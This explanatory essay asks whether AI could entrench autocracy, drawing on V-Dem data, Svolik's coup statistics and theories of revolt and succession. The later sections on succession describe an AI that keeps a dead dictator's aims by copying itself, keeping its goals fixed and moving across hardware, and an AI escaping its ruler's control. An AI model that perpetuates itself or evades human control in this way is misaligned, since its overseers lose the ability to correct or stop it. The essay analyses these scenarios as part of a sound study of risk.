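# Could AI shift world power toward autocracies and make autocracy permanent?

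## What is claimed, and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) could change which states are powerful, and so what kind of government most people live under. Some AI company leaders, security officials and researchers fear that the change will favour autocracies. They think that authoritarian states, above all China, may take the lead in AI, or catch up with democracies by drawing away enough of their talent and industry, and that autocracy may then spread and become very hard to reverse.

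People who make this argument tend to make it in one breath, but it has four steps:

1. Autocracies gain a larger share of the world's AI capability, and of the wealth and military strength that AI brings.
2. AI makes autocratic rule harder to end at home, for instance by making it cheap to watch and censor a whole population.
3. The greater weight of autocracies spreads autocracy to other countries, and weakens the outside pressure that has sometimes helped to bring dictators down.
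4. The result becomes very hard to reverse.

Any of these can be true without the others. A dictatorship with no AI industry can buy facial-recognition cameras from abroad and become harder to overthrow. China could pull ahead in AI without its rulers becoming more secure. Autocracy can also spread without AI. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Will the Shifting Economic Power Balance Topple Democracy?*, China's economic success may already have persuaded other countries that they can do without democracy. And today's autocracies could become permanent without any shift in world power, if democracies remain dominant.

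The full claim needs all four steps, so it cannot be more probable than the least likely of them. If each step has a 70% chance and the steps are independent, the full claim has about a 24% chance. The steps are surely not independent, since a China far ahead in AI would have more influence to exert abroad, and this raises the joint probability. Even so, people who make confident forecasts may have assumed some of the steps without arguing for them.

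### Who argues for it and who doubts it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his essays that AI could shift world power toward autocracies and make autocracy permanent. Anthropic makes the same case in a paper about 2028. Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, says in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that AI could give authoritarian governments new tools for surveillance and repression. He argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first.

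William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study risks to humanity's long-run future, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Governments would then face a series of decisions that are hard to reverse. They list AI-enabled autocracy among the dangers, and one of their proposals is to spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. They also worry that the people who control the most advanced AI could take over, whether or not those people live in an autocracy.

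Skeptics dispute different steps in the argument. Scholars of how technology spreads, including the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, question whether leading in AI research would give a state a lead in power. They think a state grows strong by using a new technology across its whole economy, which is slow and doesn't guarantee the inventor an advantage. Some scholars of authoritarian politics doubt that AI will do much to keep dictators in power. Historically, insiders have overthrown dictators more often than popular uprisings have, and public surveillance offers little protection against a military coup.

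### The AI terms

Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010, though the plausible range for 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5 to almost 12. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly three each year.

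These rates matter for export controls, the legal limits, chiefly American, on selling advanced chips and chip-making machines to China and some other states. If the factor of three holds, and a country under such controls learns the new algorithms as fast as everyone else, then in two years it can train the leader's current model with a ninth of the compute. By then the leader will have a better model. On these assumptions export controls keep the country years behind, and much of the argument over an AI "lead" is about how much power a state could gain from a lead of that size.

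Some developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, of their models. Anyone with enough compute can run or change such an open-weight model, whether they work at a ministry in Minsk or a start-up in Berlin, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Building the best models therefore doesn't guarantee exclusive use of them. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventors into use across an economy, state or army.

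The argument involves two kinds of AI. Surveillance AI is software, mainly facial recognition, that uses data to identify and track people. It has been on sale for years, so researchers can study its effects in places where governments bought it. Transformative AI would do most of the work people do, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nobody can study those effects yet, and findings about surveillance AI may be a poor guide to them.

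### What counts as an autocracy

An autocracy (or "non-democratic regime") is a regime whose rulers the public cannot remove through free and fair elections. Deciding which countries fit takes judgement, and researchers rely mainly on two datasets.

Polity, the older index, scores countries from −10 to +10. Its coders look at how a country chooses its chief executive, what limits the executive's power, and how freely groups can compete for influence. By convention, a country scoring −10 to −6 is an autocracy, one scoring +6 to +10 is a democracy, and one in between is an "anocracy", or mixed regime. Polity does not measure how many people may vote, so the United States scores near the top for most of the nineteenth century, even though women could not vote.

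The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, does count suffrage. It draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, and its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. Researchers also use its data to sort countries into four categories. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give the position at the end of 2025:

| Category | What marks it | Countries | Share of world population | Examples |
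|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but without enough freedom or fairness | 57 | 46% | India, Russia, Türkiye |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage and freedom of expression and association | 56 | 19% | United States, United Kingdom, Brazil |
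| Liberal democracy | The same, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and protected civil liberties | 31 | 7% | Germany, Japan, Taiwan |

By this count, 74% of the world's people live under autocracy, up from 50% in 2005. The figure is uncertain because 21 countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could put them on either side. Nord and colleagues' best estimate is 92 autocracies, but they accept anything from 84 to 105. India's classification matters more than all of those, because India has about 18% of the world's people. V-Dem called it an electoral autocracy in 2021, a year in which, The Wire reports, Freedom House rated it "partly free" and another monitoring body called it a backsliding democracy. If India were counted as a democracy, the share under autocracy would drop to about 56%. People worried about an autocratic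 lead in AI also don't usually have India in mind.

For a question about power, output matters more than headcount. Here the V-Dem figure is older: in *State of the world 2022* (2023) the project's researchers put autocracies' share of world output in 2022 at 46%. HumanProgress gives the 1992 share as 24%, and adds that trade between democracies fell from 74% of world trade in 1998 to 47% in 2022. The output figure uses purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices and so gives more weight to countries where things are cheap, China and India included. At market exchange rates the autocracies' share would be smaller. (The 2026 report also has a figure of 39% of world output, which is easy to mistake for an update. It covers the 44 countries that are currently becoming less democratic. The United States is one of them, and Russia is not, because V-Dem considers its slide complete.)

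How worrying the trend looks depends on how countries are weighted. In a 2023 paper quoted by INSEAD Knowledge, the political scientist Daniel Treisman found that the proportion of countries that are democracies had been fairly stable over 30 years, and he judged fear of a global slide into autocracy "premature". He was not writing about AI. The INSEAD article instead weights each country's score by the size of its economy and finds a decline since 1999, driven mostly by the growth of China and other non-democratic states. The fall from the peak is 65%, or 40% without China and the United States, so China does not account for all of it. I would not rely on the exact percentages, because the underlying score has its zero at the average, and a percentage fall on a scale like that has no fixed meaning.

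V-Dem's own index, weighted by output in the same way, has fallen by more than 36% from its peak of 0.60 in 2000, to its lowest level in over 50 years. The decline has two causes: autocracies have grown richer, and rich democracies have become less democratic. Only the first is a shift of power between states. Nord and colleagues attribute the sharp drop from 2024 to 2025 to one rich democracy becoming less democratic.

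### The United States as the "democratic" side

That country is the United States, which matters here because "a democratic lead in AI" nearly always means an American one. The 2026 report classifies it as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. The V-Dem Institute reports that the score fell 24% in a single year and that the country dropped from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries. Congress's power to check the president declined most, falling by a third on V-Dem's measure in 2025.

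The electoral scores for the United States have not changed, but V-Dem's experts re-rate elections only in years with national ones, so the 2025 scores still reflect the 2024 vote. The next test will be the midterm elections in November 2026. The country's classification is also uncertain. Nord and colleagues mark it as one that could still belong in the liberal category, while Steven Levitsky, a Harvard political scientist they cite, thinks it is already under some type of authoritarianism.

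By V-Dem's classification, a contest between the United States and China is still one between a democracy and a closed autocracy. But it is now less safe to assume that an American lead would stay democratic for as long as the argument requires. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which are central to making advanced chips and the machines that produce them, all remain liberal democracies.

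A country's type of regime is also a poor guide to which tools its police use. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) distinguish authoritarianism as a type of regime from authoritarianism as a set of practices. They traced six AI systems from conception to use in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including American licence-plate readers and a Chinese policing platform. They found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as pooling administrative data for law enforcement and mostly nominal human oversight, in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ strongly by regime. The study cannot show how common the features are, because it covers only six systems, selected partly for the public documents available about them. It does show that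 a country can use such systems without being an autocracy.

### What "lock-in" means

Strictly, lock-in is a state of affairs so well protected that its chance of ending in any given year is close to zero, but many writers use the word for much less durable situations. The difference can be measured by a regime's breakdown rate, *p*, which is the chance that it ends in a given year. If *p* stays constant, the regime lasts 1/*p* more years on average, and its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. Cutting the rate from 5% to 2% raises the average from 20 more years to 50, which is what "some decades longer" means. At 0.1%, the average is 1,000 years, and the chance of surviving a century is about 90%.

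The claim that AI could make autocracy last indefinitely requires the rate at which autocracies end to fall to about 0.1% and stay there through wars, disputed successions and technologies not yet invented. Evidence that AI makes protests rarer could support a fall from 5% to 2%, but a fall to 0.1% would require much more evidence.

A country can also stay autocratic, or return to autocracy, after a regime falls. Libya became an electoral democracy after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi and the elections of 2012, but it was a closed autocracy again by 2014. Autocracy may therefore last even where no single dictatorship is secure.

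Permanence is harder to achieve for the world's autocracies as a group than for any one of them. If each of today's 92 autocracies had an annual breakdown rate of only 1%, and their fates were independent, the chance that at least one would fall in any given year would be about 60%. For the whole group to become permanent, breakdown rates would have to be far lower, or autocracies would have to reliably rescue one another. Such rescues are how influence abroad could help make autocracy permanent.

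Autocracies still end. Nord and colleagues find that 70% of those that begin to democratize become democracies. But few begin. Only 18 countries, counting both autocracies and democracies, are becoming more democratic, and they have 5% of the world's population. If AI entrenches autocracy, it may do so mainly by preventing democratization from starting.

### What evidence exists for each step

The share of AI capability that autocracies hold is the easiest part of the claim to measure. Researchers can count chips, models, investment and users by country, and track where AI specialists move. These counts describe the present, so predicting future wealth and military strength from them requires economic reasoning and evidence from earlier technologies.

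Political scientists have theories of why autocracies fall and long records of when they did, which can help in judging whether AI makes autocratic rule harder to end. Economists have studied Chinese localities that bought surveillance AI. To separate cause from coincidence, they used outside factors such as the weather, which can affect protest without affecting what the police buy. Those studies can show whether unrest fell in a town or a county. The survival of a national regime is a much larger outcome, and China's regime did not break down in the period they cover.

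Evidence about the spread of autocracy abroad comes from trade data on which governments buy surveillance AI and from whom, and from the history of what happened to democracy when world power shifted before. The trade data are recent, and what happens to the buyers could have many causes other than the AI. The historical shifts are few, and each came with wars or economic crises that could also explain what happened to democracy.

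The claim of permanence is the hardest to study because no one has ever observed a regime that could not end. Researchers have only scenarios, expert surveys, forecasts, and theories about which causes of breakdown AI might remove, and they can't check any of these against an actual case.

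## Theory: what brings autocracies down, and which causes AI could remove

Coups by insiders, popular revolts, disputed successions, economic failure and defeat in war have all brought autocracies down. A regime that AI protected from only some of these would last longer but still end. Whether AI could make autocracy permanent therefore depends on how each cause works, especially on whose cooperation a ruler needs and what those people can do if they withhold it.

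### How dictators lose power

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted the authoritarian leaders who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. That leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. There were 316 such leaders, and for 303 of them he could establish clearly what happened:

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
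|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik uses "coup" for any forced removal by regime insiders, whether or not soldiers take part. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the officers' overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966 both count. Coups still outnumber the other exits even without counting leaders who lasted less than a year.

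The skeptics' doubts about public surveillance rest on figures like these, but the doubts are slightly overstated. Insiders sometimes desert a ruler only after protesters have shown that he is weak, so a regime that prevents protests may also prevent some coups.

A regime does not always fall with its ruler. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) traces 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the formal or informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. By that definition, the two Pahlavi shahs of Iran belonged to a single regime, which the 1979 revolution replaced with another autocracy. About 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to a new autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

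AI might prolong a dictator's time in office, his regime, or autocracy in his country, and these have very different lifespans. Dictators lasted about seven years on average before someone ousted them. The median regime lasted 14 years. An unbroken stretch of autocracy, which may contain several regimes, had a median length of 28 years on the Polity index and 23 on another dataset. In a given year, about 2% of monarchies fell, compared with about 13% of military regimes.

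### Coups, and the people who carry out orders

No dictator controls enough force and money to govern alone, so he has to share power with generals, party bosses or powerful families. Svolik argues that this sharing often fails because no court can enforce the deal. If the dictator takes more than his share, his allies' only remedy is to remove him, and they have to judge his intentions from poor information. Regular meetings and formal rules in bodies such as China's Politburo Standing Committee help allies notice when a leader is accumulating power. But the rules restrain him only while his allies can still overthrow him for breaking them.

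Rulers also face a threat from their own soldiers and secret police. An army strong enough to put down a revolt is strong enough to take over, and it can demand money and influence in return for its help. For this reason, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had taken power in Tunisia by removing his predecessor, kept his army small and badly equipped. An army can also refuse orders. When protests spread across Romania in December 1989, the army stopped using force against the population, and Nicolae Ceaușescu was arrested within three days.

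AI could weaken both of these checks. Armed drones would fire on a crowd when ordered to, unless someone had designed them not to. Stephen Clare, in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, suggests that autonomous weapons could give one person control of entire armies. Software that tracked officers' messages and movements could expose a plot when they had only begun to discuss it.

A dictator in that position would have little reason to keep sharing power. Svolik calls a ruler whose allies can no longer threaten him an "established autocrat", and his examples include Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi. None of the three was overthrown by his inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam, and an uprising removed Gaddafi.

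Established autocrats tend to stay in power for a long time, but one-man rule doesn't make a regime durable. Geddes and colleagues find a median life of only eight years for military and personalist regimes ("personalist" means that one man controls policy and appointments). Personalist regimes seldom outlast their leaders, so leader and regime fail at about the same rate. Svolik's established autocrats probably last longer largely because they have already beaten their rivals, which many personalist rulers never did. Still, a dictator who used AI to stop depending on his allies might be safer in office but leave a weaker regime behind.

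The ruler would also have to trust the AI and the people who train it, update it and hold the credentials that control it. Svolik warned that whatever allows soldiers to suppress the opposition also allows them to act against the regime, and the same applies to these people. A conventional coup requires many people to cooperate, and any officer the plotters approach might inform on them. If one command system controlled the whole army, a security chief and a handful of engineers might be enough to stage one. The ruler could divide control among rival teams, but then he would be sharing power again. A small state that bought its systems abroad would also have to worry that the supplier might be able to switch them off.

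It isn't clear that automation would make coups rarer. It would reduce the number of people who could block a ruler's orders, but it could also reduce the number needed to overthrow him.

### Revolt, and why elites share power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites who hold all the power give some of it away because they sometimes fear a revolt and have no other way to make their promises credible. When crowds fill the streets, the elite can offer higher wages or cheaper bread, but once the crowds go home, it has no reason to keep paying. Everyone knows this in advance, so the offer may not be enough to prevent the revolt. Giving people the vote makes the promise credible, because they can then insist on the payments later.

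*Tearing at the Seams* (Moritz von Knebel, 2026), a review of theories about how democracy arose and what AI might do to it, reports that Acemoglu and Robinson explain reforms in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany this way. They quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, as saying he meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose a revolt would be worth 3 units of income a year to the poor, after allowing for its costs and chance of failure. The elite can afford to give the poor 10 units in a year, but will do so only in years when a revolt is possible. A revolt is possible this year. People value a payment next year at 95% of the same payment now, so one unit a year forever, starting next year, is worth 19 units today.

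- The revolt is worth 3 + (3 × 19) = 60.
- If revolt is possible in one future year in ten, the elite's handouts are worth 10 + (0.1 × 10 × 19) = 29. That is less than 60, so the poor revolt unless they get the vote.
- If revolt is possible in nine future years in ten, the handouts are worth 10 + (0.9 × 10 × 19) = 181. The elite can buy peace and keep its power.

In theory, a constant threat to the elite leads to handouts without democracy. An occasional threat leads to democracy, because people who can't keep up the threat need some way to secure what they have won.

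In this model, AI's effect depends on what it changes. If drones and surveillance made a revolt so unlikely to succeed that it was worth 1 unit a year instead of 3, it would be worth 20 in total, and even occasional handouts would prevent it. If no revolt could ever succeed, the elite would not have to pay anything. But if surveillance made opportunities for revolt rarer without making revolts less dangerous, it would increase the pressure to democratize, because the value of the handouts would fall from 181 to 29 and the elite would have to offer something more permanent. Evidence that surveillance reduces the number of protests therefore doesn't show whether it protects a regime from the protests that remain.

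AI might also let elites make credible promises without elections. If a government put welfare payments under the control of a system that it could not easily alter, people would have less reason to demand the vote as a guarantee. No such system exists, and a ruler might not want to be bound by one. But in the theory, elites democratize because they have no other way to make their promises credible.

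The model also leaves out how transformative AI would change what the poor could gain from a successful revolt. If the AI's owners took most of a country's income, the poor would have more to gain from seizing it. If that gain tripled while the chance of success fell by two-thirds, the expected gain from a revolt would stay the same, before subtracting its costs.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalize when the masses are the greater threat and tighten their control when a coup by insiders is. An AI good at stopping crowds but bad at catching conspirators would then tend to produce more closed regimes, whose rulers worried mostly about their own colleagues.

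Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy. He notes that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libya had about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and Gaddafi's opponents still needed NATO air power to overthrow him. Defenders of the theory reply that a revolt doesn't have to be winnable, since it may be enough that rulers would lose a lot by putting it down. Gun ownership is also a weak test of the theory, because crowds don't need to outgun an army that has stopped shooting, as in Romania in 1989.

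Weapons may also become easier for the public to obtain. Von Knebel cites a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will be widely available to non-state groups within two decades. If so, rulers would have reason to fear their subjects again, though these armed groups could also threaten everyone else.

### Soldiers, workers and taxpayers

A ruler who has nothing to fear from his people may still need them. Von Knebel thinks that this need did more than the fear of revolt to produce democracy, and that AI could remove it. He sets out five channels through which transformative AI could favour autocracy:

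1. Rulers would have less need for the public's cooperation, because they would depend on fewer soldiers and fewer educated workers.
2. Autocrats could process information and make decisions better, which has been one of their main weaknesses.
3. The advantage could go to whoever has the fewest scruples about deploying AI carelessly.
4. AI could give autocratic leaders a military advantage that made coups less likely and autocracy less costly.
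5. AI could increase economic inequality, which makes further democratization less likely.

Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars, when governments needed very large armies and could raise them more easily by offering political rights in return. Governments also needed taxes to fund these wars, and taxpayers asked for a say. If drones do most of the fighting, governments will no longer need to trade political rights for soldiers. Von Knebel allows that taxpayers may keep some influence for longer, because governments will still need money for the drones.

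According to the argument about workers, industrial economies needed educated people, so governments and employers had an interest in universal schooling and in policies that shared wealth more widely. Von Knebel himself concedes that an individual factory owner had little reason to favour universal schooling, because it takes decades to bring benefits and those benefits spread across the whole economy.

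The wider the gap between rich and poor, the more wealth a democratic majority might redistribute, and so the harder the rich will fight to prevent democracy. Von Knebel accepts that the evidence about AI's effect on inequality is mixed, and that some studies find that AI narrows gaps within occupations.

The idea that autocracies gain an advantage from having fewer scruples has the least support. Autocracies may well be quicker to deploy autonomous weapons, but a government that deploys them carelessly can harm itself. In the six cases that Sania, Ziosi and Barez traced, democracies were using policing systems with many of the same features as those used by autocracies.

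Von Knebel's paper reviews theories, so it cannot show how large any of these effects would be. It is also mainly about democracies in decline. Applied to existing autocracies, its argument implies that rulers would lose several of the reasons that led past rulers to open up. That would make democratization less likely to start, but the regimes could still fall to rival autocrats.

#### The comparison with oil states

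Some oil-rich countries already give an idea of how a government behaves when it needs little work from its people. A state that earns most of its money from oil can hire foreigners to run the wells, and it doesn't have to collect much tax, so it has no need to bargain with taxpayers. Political scientists call this kind of country a rentier state. It can give its citizens jobs, cheap fuel and healthcare while denying them any political power.

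Von Knebel also argues that the rich have less to fear from democracy when they can move their money abroad, because a government that taxes them too heavily will lose that money. Owners of oilfields, which cannot be moved, have more to lose from a democratic majority and so more reason to support a dictatorship. This may help explain why the Gulf states have become rich without becoming democratic.

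If AI did most of the work, a government could get its income from data centres, as some autocracies now get theirs from oil. It would need neither its citizens' taxes nor their labour, and could keep them content by providing services. Von Knebel thinks autocracies of this kind might be the most stable of all, since they could have popular support as well as control.

History only partly supports the comparison. Iran, Iraq and Libya were already producing oil when their kings were overthrown, but a new autocracy followed each time. Geddes and colleagues find that of the eight countries where an autocratic monarchy ended after 1945, only Nepal replaced it with a democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although von Knebel cites research suggesting that democracies with oil-based economies are more likely to slide back into autocracy. These cases suggest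 that a government with little need of taxpayers can put off democracy for a long time, but not that its rulers become impossible to overthrow.

Compute also differs from oil in that chips become obsolete within years, while oil can stay in the ground for decades and remain useful. A country that can't make advanced chips must keep buying them from abroad. Software can also be copied and taken out of the country. A regime that got its income from data centres might therefore depend less on its own people but more on foreign suppliers.

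Workers displaced by AI lose the power that came from threatening to strike, since nobody needs their labour. But they also have no wages to lose by protesting, and a strong reason to protest. A rich regime could pay them off, as the Gulf states do with their citizens. Much poorer regimes also try to buy support. Before protests reached Syria in 2011, Bashar al-Assad's government froze electricity prices, increased heating oil subsidies and raised public salaries. Protests broke out anyway, and within weeks the government was firing live rounds at demonstrators.

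A regime may be in most danger during the transition to AI labour. People could lose their jobs before the state earned enough from AI to support them, and while the army and police were still staffed by people, whose relatives could be among the unemployed. A government that survived this period would face much less risk from labour unrest afterwards.

### Economic failure and what rulers know

Economic failure brings down autocracies through the other causes, so Svolik's table doesn't list it separately. Romania had nearly a decade of severe shortages before the 1989 uprising. An economic crisis can also give a general an excuse for a coup or leave the ruler unable to pay his allies.

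Whether economic crises appear to destabilize dictatorships depends on what researchers count as a breakdown. Adam Przeworski and his co-authors concluded in *Democracy and Development* that they don't. Geddes and colleagues object that the book measured unbroken stretches of autocracy, which end only when a country becomes a democracy. Its result therefore shows that crises don't make democratization more likely. If one dictatorship collapsed in a crisis and another replaced it, the data would not have recorded a breakdown.

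AI could help autocrats by making their countries richer, which would give them more to hand out. It might also help them run the economy. Soviet planners could not process enough information to allocate resources well, and von Knebel thinks this is the disadvantage of autocracies most likely to vanish. A government that doesn't care about privacy can collect all its data in one place and train AI systems on it.

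But rulers also lack good information because people lie to them. A provincial official who invents harvest figures will still have reason to do so when a machine reads them, and citizens who know that the state is listening will say what it wants to hear. Sensors and satellite images would get around some of this, because they show what is growing in a field and even where people gather, but they are much worse at showing what those people think. The resulting errors in predicting dissent matter for the evidence from China.

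A ruler could also get worse advice from AI than from people if he or his officials had trained it to agree with him. Advisers have long told rulers what they wanted to hear, and automation might make this harder to notice.

### Defeat abroad

Foreign intervention accounts for only 16 of the 303 exits in Svolik's count, but his data begin in 1946, just after foreign armies had destroyed the regimes of Hitler and Mussolini. Clare lists these cases along with imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge, and concludes that outside powers, internal resistance and failed successions have been the three main forces ending totalitarian rule, meaning autocracy that demands complete subservience from the whole population.

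Clare thinks a large enough lead in AI could remove this danger. The leading state could conquer its rivals, or threaten them until they gave up control of critical systems, and then watch for anyone developing technology that might challenge it. Whether an AI lead could become that large is mostly an economic and military question. If several states had comparable systems, AI would help each state defend itself but would also help its enemies.

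Nuclear weapons already protect some autocracies from invasion, but rivals can do damage without invading, by imposing sanctions, arming an insurgency or withdrawing support from a client. Autocratic patrons can extend a regime's life considerably, but only while they have the strength and interest to help. Geddes and colleagues, in a 2014 article, described Syria's regime as "falling as we write". Help from Russia and Iran kept Assad in power for another decade, and he fell in December 2024, when neither was willing or able to rescue him again.

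### Succession and the argument for permanence

Even a dictator whom nobody can overthrow will die. His heirs may fight over the succession, or the winner may not believe in the system. This problem is central to the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (previewed on the blog Econlib in 2005 and published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008). The best thing about the main totalitarian regimes, he writes, is that they did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began to introduce markets.

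Caplan asks whether totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by accident. He thinks one could last much longer if it could reliably choose successors as committed as its founder. Freer countries make this difficult, because leaders can see that people there live better. He therefore worries most about a single world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison and no foreign power to intervene. In a later Econlib post (2008), he warns that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes could make lasting totalitarianism more likely.

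Some autocracies have partly solved the succession problem without AI. North Korea's Kim family has twice passed power from father to son. In Syria, Hafez al-Assad chose his son Basil as his successor. When Basil died in a car accident in 1994, Assad recalled another son, Bashar, who was training as an eye doctor in London, and spent his last years removing potential challengers. Bashar succeeded him, and the regime lasted another 24 years. In China, the Communist Party developed term limits and retirement rules that governed the handover from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao. These rules depended on a balance between two coalitions in the party, as Svolik's theory would suggest, and Xi Jinping had the presidential term limit abolished in 2018.

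Clare describes how AI could solve the problem of succession more completely. Before his death, the dictator would instruct an advanced AI to go on pursuing his aims, and give it control of the state's weapons, surveillance and cybersecurity. The AI would keep many copies of itself, use error-correcting software to keep its goals the same in every copy, and move to new machines when its hardware began to wear out. The dictator would then have no successor who might reject his aims.

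Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many kinds of values without any loss. They argue that it would also make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. An AGI could itself apply the values of an institution's founder to new situations, whereas a written constitution depends on judges and officials, who reinterpret it even when its words stay the same.

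This argument is about what would be possible, not whether anyone will do it or whether that person would be a dictator. The same methods could preserve a democratic constitution.

Dictators would have particular difficulty using AI systems to solve the succession problem. If a dictator's heirs can alter the system, the winner of a power struggle could change its instructions. To prevent this, he must build a system that resists alteration by whoever holds power, including himself while he is alive. He would have to give up control over his own army to a machine that he could not correct if it misunderstood him, and he could never test how it would behave after his death. Rulers who fear even a vice-president might not take that risk. They could arrange for the restriction to begin only when they die, but then the people who control its activation would become the new kingmakers.

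The system might also have goals that conflict with the ruler's, in which case his attempt to secure his regime would end it. The legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are as exposed to this risk as democracies. He says autonomous AI built into a government's basic functions will exercise a kind of power that neither law nor the state can hold to account, however strict the regime. His argument is mostly conceptual, and his examples are systems such as software agents that manage money on blockchains, which may be hard to regulate but are far from displacing a government. His argument does show that dictators have no special protection, because arresting programmers doesn't help if the programmers themselves don't understand what the system will do.

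If an AI escaped its ruler's control, the result could be worse for everyone than the dictatorship, but it would not be the permanent autocracy that the argument predicts.

Rival states are the other obstacle to permanent autocracy. *What is lock-in* quotes Riedel, who defines lock-in as a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, whose values don't change over time. By that definition, a dictatorship that exists alongside other independent countries is not lock-in, however secure it is at home. Caplan also thinks an enduring totalitarian world is far less likely if the number of independent countries doesn't fall.

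Clare also considers a more modest outcome, in which a large country's government uses AI to entrench itself at home without dominating other countries. The government would not have to lead the world in AI, because it could buy, copy or steal what it needed. This is easier to imagine than world domination and requires no shift of world power. But the regime would have to survive indefinitely, whatever its neighbours might do or invent. Clare thinks stable totalitarianism is far from the most likely future, partly because so many people would resist it.

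### How close to zero the rate must be

A half-life expresses a breakdown rate as the time after which a regime has an even chance of having fallen. If the yearly rate *p* is constant, the half-life is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*) years.

| Yearly breakdown rate | Half-life | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 5 years | almost none |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.6% |
| 2% (monarchies) | 34 years | 13% |
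| 0.5% | 138 years | 61% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% |

The 5% row is close to the historical norm, since the median regime in Geddes and colleagues' data lasted 14 years. If AI cut such a regime's annual risk of falling tenfold, to 0.5%, the regime would probably outlive everyone now under its rule, and for them it would hardly differ from a permanent one. Yet its chance of lasting a thousand years would be less than 1%. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the shorter of the periods Finnveden and his co-authors consider, its annual risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

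Removing most causes of breakdown would not be enough to make an autocracy permanent. As a rough illustration, suppose a regime has a 5% yearly risk of breakdown, divided among causes in the same proportions as the exits in Svolik's table. (The proportions wouldn't match exactly, because he counts leaders, not regimes.) If AI eliminated all coups, uprisings and public pressure to democratize, assassination and foreign intervention would remain, with 12% of the original risk. The yearly risk would be 0.6% and the half-life about 116 years. Nearly all further gains would have to come from reducing those two risks, which looked least important at the start, and the risk from succession, which the table leaves out.

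Assuming a constant rate of collapse can overstate a regime's chance of lasting, because regimes tend to fall in occasional bad years. A regime with a 0.1% risk of falling each year has a 90% chance of lasting a century. If it also meets one severe crisis each century, such as a war or the failure of the system that controls its army, and has an even chance of surviving each one, its chance of lasting a century drops to 45%, and its chance of lasting five centuries is about 2%.

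## Economic reasoning: how an AI lead could become a lead in world power

A dictator whom nobody at home can overthrow changes the balance of world power only if his country also gains strength relative to others. Even if it built the best AI models, its companies and public services would have to use them to produce more, and its government would have to turn some of the extra output into military strength. Other countries would then have to fear his country, or depend on it for something they could not get elsewhere.

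### What each link requires

A model can write software in minutes, but raising a nation's output also takes electricity, machines, raw materials and people who reorganise their work. No country has most of the world's supply of these, so countries that don't build the models may get much of the benefit. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American AI systems teach workers in Germany to build better robots with the machines they already have. The robots would be in Germany, but who profited would depend on competition among the sellers. If only one American company sold this help, it could charge nearly as much as the help was worth. If several competed, German manufacturers might keep most of the profit.

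Higher output gives a state more money for its army, but AI could also provide some military advantages directly. For example, a state could use an AI to find flaws in the software of a rival's power grid, even if that AI added nothing to national output. The state would still need access to the AI, and private companies now build most frontier models. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, compares the US government's roughly $3.3 billion in funding for non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024.

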